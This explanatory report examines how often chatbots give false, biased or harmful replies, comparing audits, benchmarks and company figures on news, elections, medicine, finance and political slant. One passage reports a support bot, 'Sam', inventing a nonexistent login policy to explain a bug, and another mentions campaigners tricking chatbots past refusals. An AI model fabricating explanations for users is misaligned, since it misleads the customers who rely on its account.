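# False, biased and harmful chatbot replies, and whether structured dialogue reduces them

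## How a chatbot produces a reply, and how its errors are counted

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in conversation, usually in writing. Airlines, banks and shops use chatbots to handle customer questions, and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject. Many now run on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes a reply piece by piece, choosing likely continuations. Some replies are false, some treat groups of people unequally, and some can hurt the reader or a third person. Developers have tried several remedies, including limiting the conversation to steps they wrote in advance. To judge such a remedy, readers need some idea of where in the process errors arise and what a published error rate measures.

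### From question to answer

Suppose a customer of an online shop types "Can I get a refund after 40 days?", but the shop gives refunds only within 30 days.

A rule-based chatbot uses rules to choose among replies that people wrote beforehand. The program first assigns the message an intent, a label from a fixed list for what the user is asking for. If a customer asks about returning an item after 40 days, the right label might be "refund policy". The program then displays the text stored under that label, perhaps "We accept returns within 30 days of purchase." If the words "40 days" lead it to the label "delivery time" instead, the customer receives a correct statement about shipping that does not answer the question. The label can also be right and the stored text wrong, because its writer made a mistake or because the shop changed its policy and nobody updated the text. Every customer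 who asks then gets the same wrong answer until someone edits it.

In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The same reply linked to a page of the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for both the reply and the page, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked, but an Air Canada spokesperson said it was developed before generative AI was available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. If so, the error probably came from an incorrect script, although news outlets often present the episode as an AI inventing a policy.

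A language model instead answers the refund question by computing which pieces of text are likely to follow the customer's message and any instructions from the shop's developers. It adds one piece and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is, but Rüdel and Leidner (2023) note in *Control in Hybrid Chatbots* that some randomness often remains even at zero, so the same question can produce different answers. This procedure doesn't require the shop's policy. If the policy isn't in the text the model receives, a likely continuation resembles refund policies in general, and the customer may read that he has 60 days. This is a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given.

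In April 2025, the coding tool Cursor was logging users out when they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users who complained received an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The company had no such policy. Sam was a bot that had generated the explanation itself, so there was no faulty script to correct.

Many designs fall between these two. Rüdel (whose company sells chatbot software) and Leidner rank designs by how much of the chatbot's behaviour an engineer can determine beforehand. Purely rule-based systems are at the top and a language model used as is is at the bottom. More control takes more work to set up, so a company might prepare answers to its most important questions and leave the rest to a model. This is one kind of hybrid system, in which fixed program logic controls some steps and a language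 model handles others.

The remedies that later sections compare act at different points in this process. Structured dialogue restricts the chatbot to prepared moves or a prepared order of moves. For instance, it may translate each message into a short standard phrase and then follow a written flow. The wording of the reply may be fixed or generated. Grounding gives the model documents to answer from, and checking inspects messages or draft replies for problems; both leave the conversation unscripted. Better training changes the model itself so that it produces fewer bad replies. Engineers use "guardrail" for any control around a model at the time of use, which covers flows and checks but not training.

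### False, biased and harmful replies

A false reply contradicts the facts, as when the chatbot promises 60 days and the shop allows 30.

A biased reply treats someone differently because of a group they belong to or seem to belong to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes a test for this. The user opens with a name that is more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." A second model grades whether the replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. The test compares pairs of conversations because bias is often invisible in a single reply. For example, a fairy tale about a princess waiting for rescue may seem unremarkable unless the reader knows that only users with names like Ashley receive it.

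A harmful reply can hurt the user or somebody else. The categories in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a later safety report, include self-harm, extremism, violent crime and, for teenagers, eating disorders. An accurate reply can still be harmful, for example if it gives a teenager with an eating disorder tips for hiding skipped meals.

One reply can fall into two categories. If the shop's chatbot tells only customers with women's names that a refund requires proof of identity, and the shop has no such rule, the reply is both false and biased. A fact-checker who read only that reply would catch the false claim but miss the bias.

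Many tests of chatbots measure whether the supplied document supports a reply, which is different from whether the reply is true. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined answers that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's NotebookLM gave to questions about a fixed set of documents. It found hallucinations in 12 of 40 replies, including a claim that did not appear in the document cited for it. Such a claim may still be true. Conversely, a reply that faithfully repeats an outdated policy page is false even though the page fully supports it, and a checker that compares the reply with the page will pass it.

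Some researchers count more than factual errors as hallucinations. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, marked 251 of 800 replies from real conversations (31.4%) as hallucinations. Of these, 157 contradicted the facts, 85 conflicted with the user's request, and 9 were inconsistent with themselves or with the conversation. In one example of a conflict with the request, a user asked how to make amphetamine and the model instead described what the drug is. Ren and colleagues marked no factual error in that reply. Factual contradictions alone made up 19.6% of the sample.

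### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions graded by a set method. Developers often choose hard questions, because easy ones no longer separate good models from better ones. OpenAI builds its safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use. On these hard prompts, OpenAI gives GPT-5.4 Thinking a score of 0.790 for harassment, meaning that 21% of replies broke the company's policy. On conversations broadly representative of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the same model's replies would comply, a failure rate of about 0.05%. The first failure rate is roughly 450 times the second, and both are for the model without any further safeguards.

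A hard benchmark is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but the comparison does not always hold in live use. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its messages were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments. *Predicting LLM safety before release* examines kinds of bad behaviour whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Hard prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while replaying real conversations with the new model predicted it 92% of the time.

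In an audit, outsiders pose as users and question the finished product. This tests the developer's instructions, documents and guardrails along with the model. Auditors can also send the refund question under fifty different names, which makes audits well suited to finding bias. But a failure rate of 30% applies only to the questions the auditors chose, and customers may ask easier or harder ones. Audits also tend to be small. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, 2 of 15 replies from NotebookLM contained hallucinations, compared with 6 of 15 from ChatGPT. With so few replies, that difference could easily be due to chance.

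*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found more hallucinations in conversations with people than in those with simulated users, and attributes this to people asking for specifics, such as an exact weather forecast or a web link. However, the people flagged errors in their own conversations, while third parties flagged those in the simulated ones, so part of the difference may come from how errors were marked.

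Samples of real conversations most closely reflect how people use chatbots, but their coverage depends on what the researchers keep. Ren and colleagues took their sample from a public collection of a million conversations dating from April to August 2023. They kept only English conversations with exactly two replies, discarded unsafe or toxic ones, and left out groups of requests that mainly concerned stories or computer code. Their figures therefore don't cover harmful replies, and they concern models that companies have long since replaced. It was also hard to decide what counted as an error. Agreement among the three annotators was moderate, at 0.591 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

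Companies have more recent conversations, but outsiders generally cannot inspect them because they are private. As a substitute, OpenAI has tested about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, but it cautions that older conversations may not reveal failures that occur in current use. Other models do much of the grading in the company's own measurements, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that these graders may make errors. Conversation logs also don't record what the user did next. In Moffatt's case, the damage came from two plane tickets he bought after the chat.

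### Errors per claim, reply, conversation or user

An error rate depends on its denominator. A rate per question can include all questions or only those the chatbot attempted, because a chatbot can abstain by declining to answer or stating that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Judged by correct answers alone, the older model is slightly better, though it made almost three times as many errors. As a share of attempted answers, the newer model's error rate was 54% and the older model's was 76%.

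Most replies contain several claims, so the share of replies with an error can differ from the share of claims that are false. In a persuasion experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 12,681 checkable claims in 6,324 chatbot messages, about two per message, with a median of seven per conversation. That was nearly three times the density of claims in an earlier study with the same persuasion prompt, probably because the model was newer. When a chatbot makes more claims per reply, more of its replies can contain an error even if each claim is as reliable as before.

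OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both rates for four older models with access to the web:

| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with at least one major wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The o3 model did marginally better than GPT-4o per claim but worse per reply. The columns also differ in strictness, since the second counts only major errors.

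The step from replies to conversations follows the same arithmetic. Take a chatbot that errs in 1% of its replies. If errors are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that ten replies in a row are all correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one error is the remainder:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%.

Errors within a conversation are often not independent. A customer wrongly told that he has 60 days to return an item will probably ask how to send it back, and the model writes its next reply with the wrong figure already in the conversation. Some subjects are also harder than others, and a conversation tends to stay on its subject. Both effects concentrate errors in fewer conversations. If every conversation were either all wrong or all right, the same 1% error rate would affect only 1% of ten-reply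 conversations.

In Ren and colleagues' data, errors clustered in the same conversations. Each conversation had two replies, and 31.4% of all replies were wrong. If errors were independent, about 53% of conversations would have had at least one wrong reply, but only 40.8% did. Both replies were wrong in 88 of the 400 conversations, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Errors also cluster within single replies. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Gemini replies with any hallucinations had four on average.

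Rates per user are harder to obtain because they require linking each person's conversations over time. If errors are independent, a person who reads 100 replies from the chatbot with the 1% error rate has a 63% chance of seeing at least one error. For rare and serious harms, the number of people affected may matter more than any percentage. OpenAI's harassment estimate is about 466 violations per million replies before other safeguards, and it would be the same whether 466 people received one each or a few dozen received them repeatedly.

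## How often chatbots state falsehoods

Auditors who questioned consumer chatbots in 2025 and 2026 reported failure rates from 0% to 90%. Much of this spread comes from what they asked and what they counted as a failure. When only wrong or outdated statements count as failures, most results lie between about 5% and 36% of replies. In the Reuters Institute's yearly survey, the share of respondents who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) and the broadcasters' own study, described next.

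### News

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four chatbots the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports the results. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" The broadcasters used the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Their journalists graded 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding words that imply a judgement the source did not make).

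Of these replies, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The 20%, which includes misquotations and outdated information, is a better estimate of how often the chatbots got facts seriously wrong, because a reply with correct facts and no source could count towards the 45%. The title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), therefore goes too far by presenting the 45% as misrepresentation.

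Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its replies, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots, mainly because 72% of its replies had serious sourcing problems. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini took part of its answer from a satirical radio segment and presented the jokes as reporting. It linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

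The study's design probably raised some of these rates. Each question began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few ordinary users would ask for this, and it gave the chatbots more chances to misattribute something. The graders also worked for the organisations whose journalism was at issue, while the EBU was pressing regulators to act. Both points matter more for sourcing and editorialising than for plain factual errors, which leave graders less room for judgement.

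Advanced Television reported that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. A newer test by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, used different chatbots and methods. The company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of replies contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. For questions about elections, the figure was nearly 36%.

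At this scale Forum AI relied on AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. The remaining disagreement could shift the result considerably. Suppose the judges mislabel 14% of the good replies as wrong and 14% of the wrong replies as good. If 22% of replies are really wrong, the judges will report

0.22 × 0.86 + 0.78 × 0.14 ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

The judges may not err in those proportions, and if they miss more errors than they invent, the true rate is above 30%.

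Chatbots do worse when asked where a news story came from. Columbia University's Tow Center asked eight AI search tools to identify news articles and their publishers. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Search was completely wrong on 57% of its 200 queries and completely right on 28%, and that Perplexity, the best of the eight, was wrong on 37%. Most people seldom ask chatbots to do this task, and a chatbot that fails it may still describe the events correctly.

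Some auditors instead test whether a chatbot repeats a claim they already know to be false. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots in August 2025 and found that they spread the false claims 35% of the time. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR ran a year later, using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these narratives and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims about fake images and other viral content, sometimes after the charity had published a correction.

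### Elections

Most questions about how to vote have an official answer, which makes them easier to grade than questions about the news. In June 2026 de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models with web search on voting in ten US states. They work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions and 5 leading ones built on false or disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 replies.

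A language model pointed out possible problems, and analysts then graded the 1,800 replies to ordinary questions against answers prepared from official sources. Of the English replies, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. A reply counted as incomplete if its central answer was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

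Some of the inaccurate replies could also lead people to lose their vote or break the law. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4, a day late. Replies also repeatedly suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which some states restrict, with criminal penalties for violations.

In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete replies fell to 55%, and the outdated or inaccurate share rose from 12% to 18%. Every model did worse, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell only from 89% accurate and complete to 82%, while Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. Omissions account for about 64% of the overall decline. Spanish speakers more often received the right basic answer without the exceptions or deadlines they needed, even though the Spanish replies were about as long as the English ones.

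The models did better on the leading questions, refuting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. They affirmed it in only 4 of 300 English replies and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the claims concerned well-known controversies that journalists had already checked. Five of the six models failed in both languages to refute a vaguer claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

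De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits and controversies, so the rates they found probably exceed the national average. They also tested five of the six models through the interface for developers, which may lack safeguards built into the public apps. OpenAI has since connected ChatGPT to voting information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials. The connection was available across languages in the US by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

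A test of seven public products that October nevertheless found a similar rate of error. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search, and took the wording of its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), whose organisation commissioned the test, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, close to the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues found in English. Only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. Across all questions, including those about candidates and likely winners, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

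Error rates varied widely between products. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Gardner also counted failures to answer, which an audit that graded only completed answers would miss. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, a technical error or no response, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

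### Public information, medicine and personal finance

Full Fact's benchmark is unusual because it repeats its questions every day. The charity tested leading AI models for ten weeks, and its staff graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that models answered many of the questions reliably, and that none repeated the central misinformation around the more sensitive civic topics. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and in a handful of cases the answers were inconsistent over time.

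Several models also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer can be correct for most British readers but false for a reader in Scotland, so its grade depends on whether the grader penalises the missing qualification.

Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of answers were rated "highly problematic" in a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek on medical questions. This rating reflects severity, and "problematic" is a broader term than "false", so the figure is not directly comparable with a count of factual errors. A fifth is still a lot in medicine, where people may act on what they read.

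The highest headline failure rate for a single subject is in personal finance. Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers, asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, on topics such as debt, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. It published the results as *Artificial Authority*. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that the 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time.

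To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. An answer with four correct facts out of five failed. The breakdown that Randall gives makes it possible to estimate how many of the failures involved falsehoods, assuming that each failure has one type:

- General incompleteness made up 37.1% of failures, and missing figures, limits or deadlines another 18.4%. Together these omissions come to 55.5% of failures, or about 32% of all answers.
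- Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated rules 2.3%, which together come to about 5% of all answers.
- Other types made up the remaining 36% of failures, or about 21% of all answers.

Even if every answer in the last group was false, only about a quarter of all answers were wrong rather than incomplete. Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result, since its customers are advisers, who compete with free chatbots. But omissions can also cost people money, since someone who learns the correct tax rate but not the filing deadline may still pay a penalty.

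### How company figures compare

In ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found major incorrect claims in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's replies and 20.6% of GPT-4o's, both lower than most of these headline rates. GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT when the broadcasters ran their test. Its rate is almost the same as the 20% of replies in which their journalists found serious accuracy problems, leaving aside sourcing and context. The match is partly coincidence, because the broadcasters pooled four chatbots and asked only about news, while OpenAI covered whatever its users asked.

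The 4.8% figure for gpt-5-thinking is harder to compare with later audits. It covers only major errors and comes from a model that takes extra time to reason, while many people use faster or free versions. Questions about recently changed laws are also probably less common in ordinary use than in an election audit. A user who asks mostly about settled facts may well see an error rate near OpenAI's, but a voter in Arizona asking about a mail ballot should expect a higher one.

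### What a 59% "hallucination rate" means

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers, publishes a number that readers can easily mistake for an error rate. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and records whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains. The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves out the correct answers:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions).

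The rate thus measures how often a model guessed when it could not answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Astra and Opus ran at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most work before answering, but Carbon ran at high effort.

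The invented counts below, for 1,000 questions each, show how little the rate reveals about the share of answers that are false.

| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 118 | 82 | 59% | 12.9% |
| B | 400 | 354 | 246 | 59% | 46.9% |
| C | 400 | 24 | 576 | 4% | 5.7% |

When Models A and B fail to answer a question correctly, both give a wrong answer 59% of the time and no answer the rest of the time. A fails on far fewer questions, so a much smaller share of its answers is false. Model C answers as many questions correctly as B, but it gives 330 fewer wrong answers and leaves 330 more questions unanswered.

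The same formula would give o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucination rates of 99% and 33% on SimpleQA, although the two models answered nearly the same share of questions correctly. The measure is useful for predicting what a model will do when it lacks the answer, such as when a shop's chatbot has never received the refund policy, but not for predicting how often that will happen.

### Why the rates differ so much

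The choice of questions alone can change the measured rate of problems severalfold. In the broadcasters' study, 48% of replies to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the same chatbots' replies to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Saturn's failure rate rose from 46% on its easiest questions to 88% on problems involving several tax rules at once.

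Chatbots' answers also depend on how a question is worded. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. In 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check. The same models would have scored higher on a test with only narrow questions.

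Rules that have recently changed cause many of the remaining errors. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling bars officials from rejecting a mail ballot solely because the voter omitted or miswrote the date. All six models gave the old rule in at least one language. In Arizona, five of the six gave an outdated deadline for fixing a signature problem, and no model exceeded 70% accuracy on the state's questions. De la Fuente and colleagues infer from the models' similar scores there that current information was hard for all of them to find. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that some models handled layered rules better than others.

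Web access can help with outdated facts if the model uses it. Search was available throughout the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, but some replies to ordinary questions cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of those replies were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. This correlation may not be causal, because models may skip the search more often on certain kinds of question. Among replies that cited sources, citing more brought no clear benefit. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but Gemini cited about three times as many sources as GPT-5.5.

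Search can also introduce errors, as the satirical radio segment shows. The British consumer organisation Which? repeatedly found AI tools citing vague, nonexistent or dubious sources, including old forum threads. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that a study for The New York Times found that 37% to 56% of answers in Google's AI summaries, depending on the model, lacked support in the sources they cited, though those answers could still be true.

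The definition of an error has the most consistent effect on the reported rate. Five of the audits publish enough detail to compare a broad count of failures with a narrower count of wrong or outdated statements.

| Audit | Broad count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news | 45% with any significant issue | 20% with a significant accuracy issue |
| Forum AI, elections | 90% failing on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 36% with a factual error |
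| De la Fuente and colleagues, voting, in English | 29% inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 12% inaccurate or outdated |
| Gardner, all election questions | 10.9% with a clear error or misleading claim | 5.1% with a clear factual error |
| Saturn, personal finance | 57% missing or misstating something required | at most about 25% with something other than an omission |

In every row, the narrower count is less than half the broad one. A developer trying to stop a chatbot from inventing rules needs the narrower count, but a voter deciding whether to rely on a reply without checking it would find one that includes dangerous omissions more useful.

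### What has changed over time

Comparisons over time are less reliable than the individual rates, because auditors often change their questions or the products they test between rounds. In one of the better comparisons, the BBC's part of the news study, the share of replies with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The second round used the free versions of the chatbots, which should have made improvement harder. But the project team had also revised its method, and questions about current news can't stay the same for long.

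States United, an American organisation that works on elections, found a steeper fall. In September and October 2025, it collected 497 replies to common voter questions and found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI summaries and 8.2% of ChatGPT's replies. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 replies. But partway through the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, which contain no claims about voting that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 replies were such lists.

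That explanation doesn't apply to ChatGPT's improvement, although the second round covered three states and the first covered six. States United also defined errors narrowly, checking whether specific claims, such as a registration deadline, matched official sources. By that standard, ChatGPT made no errors, even though 88.9% of its answers about candidates for governor left out at least one candidate. Later tests by de la Fuente and colleagues and by Gardner, which used different questions and covered more states, again found errors in ChatGPT's voting answers.

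In NewsGuard's tests, by contrast, the share of replies that spread a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Some of the increase may be due to chatbots refusing fewer questions. In the broadcasters' studies, refusals fell from 3% of questions to 0.5%, and a chatbot that stops refusing can spread more falsehoods without becoming less accurate on the questions it answers. The better results from August 2026 cover only foreign propaganda, so they do not show that the rate has fallen across NewsGuard's usual topics.

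OpenAI's traffic figures, measured with one method, show a clear fall in errors from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking. These figures, the BBC's comparison and ChatGPT's results in the States United test suggest that newer chatbots made fewer serious errors than the ones they replaced on broadly similar questions. The Next Web says the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved", but its evidence is Forum AI's study, which used a different task. Full Fact's daily repetitions also complicate comparisons between models. If the same model can be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, an apparent change between two models may be only variation within one of them when a test asks each question once.

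## How often chatbots give biased or harmful replies

Published rates of biased and harmful replies range from below 0.01% to above 80%. The lowest rates come from companies that sample everyday conversations. The highest come from campaigners who pose as vulnerable teenagers and use simple tricks to get around the chatbot's refusals. Both sets of figures can be correct, because most people never ask the questions that produce the worst replies.

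### Unequal treatment

The main way to find unequal treatment is the paired test, which compares replies to two requests that differ in a clue about the user or about a person the request describes. OpenAI's comparison of users named Brian and Ashley is one example. Such tests are older than chatbots. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes how economists sent employers résumés that were identical except for the names, and found that White-sounding names brought more calls back than Black-sounding ones.

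A chatbot can reply differently to identical requests, so researchers need to collect many replies to each version of a request and then decide which differences matter. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) gives an example of a difference that doesn't reflect a stereotype: the chatbot asked Jack "How's it going?" and Jill "How is your day going?"

OpenAI studied how ChatGPT answered millions of real requests when it knew the user's name. GPT-4o judged whether differences between replies to users with different names reflected harmful stereotypes, and found that they did in about 0.1% of cases. On older models the rate reached about 1% for some kinds of task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate. Long, open-ended replies were the most likely to contain a stereotype, especially replies to "Write a story". Accuracy and hallucination rates were the same whatever the name.

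GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial and ethnic ones. It also flagged fewer racial stereotypes, which may be because they are rarer or because GPT-4o is worse at detecting them. The models in the study are now old, but OpenAI ran a version of the test on GPT-5.6 in 2026.

A name is only one clue to a person's identity. Models have made racist decisions based on dialect alone, according to research that *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews, and the prose of a résumé can reveal its writer's background even without a name. The same review describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts and found that different clues to the same group changed the models' replies in only partly overlapping ways. The size and direction of the apparent bias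 depended on the clue. OpenAI's 0.1% therefore applies to names, and the rate could be higher or lower for a user whose dialect or life story reveals the same group.

Independent researchers don't always find more bias than the companies do. Vohra and Ravikiran, whose work the review also covers, had models assess applications for jobs and loans and cases for medical triage that differed only by name. They had registered 36 comparisons in advance, and none showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because chance alone produces some apparent effects. With 36 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one spurious result is

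1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that asking a model to rate the applications instead of ranking them changed the results about as much as the applicants' demographics did. An auditor who tried only one format could mistake the effect of the format for bias, or miss a bias that appears only in the other format.

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT is fair to its user, while Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models are fair to applicants and patients who never see the conversation. A chatbot could pass one test and fail the other. An audit that counted only refusals would also miss a chatbot that answers everyone but gives some users worse advice. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) addresses this by taking cases where models agree to help and comparing the language of their advice to users with different identities.

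### Political slant

Tests for political bias vary the user's apparent politics. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the strongly conservative version, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use the military.

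GPT-5 Thinking then graded each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These scores are not shares of biased replies, and even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

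Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, but emotional questions produced a moderate amount. Strongly liberal questions made the models' replies less balanced than strongly conservative questions did.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Those replies include recipes, computer code and homework. If one reply in 100 concerned politics, a rate of 0.01% across all replies would be 1% of the political ones, and someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to discuss politics would see bias far more often than the average user.

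Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

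The test conditions favoured some models. Claude ran with the standing instructions from Anthropic's own app, which ask for political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably change the result, so GPT-5's five-point deficit may not reflect the model itself. Llama 4's low score depends partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, it disagreed most with the original grades on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

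Even-handedness is also different from balance within a reply. A model that writes equally forceful one-sided essays for both parties scores well on Anthropic's main measure, but OpenAI's grader would give a lower score for one-sided coverage unless the user had requested it. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its replies, and Grok 4 in 34%.

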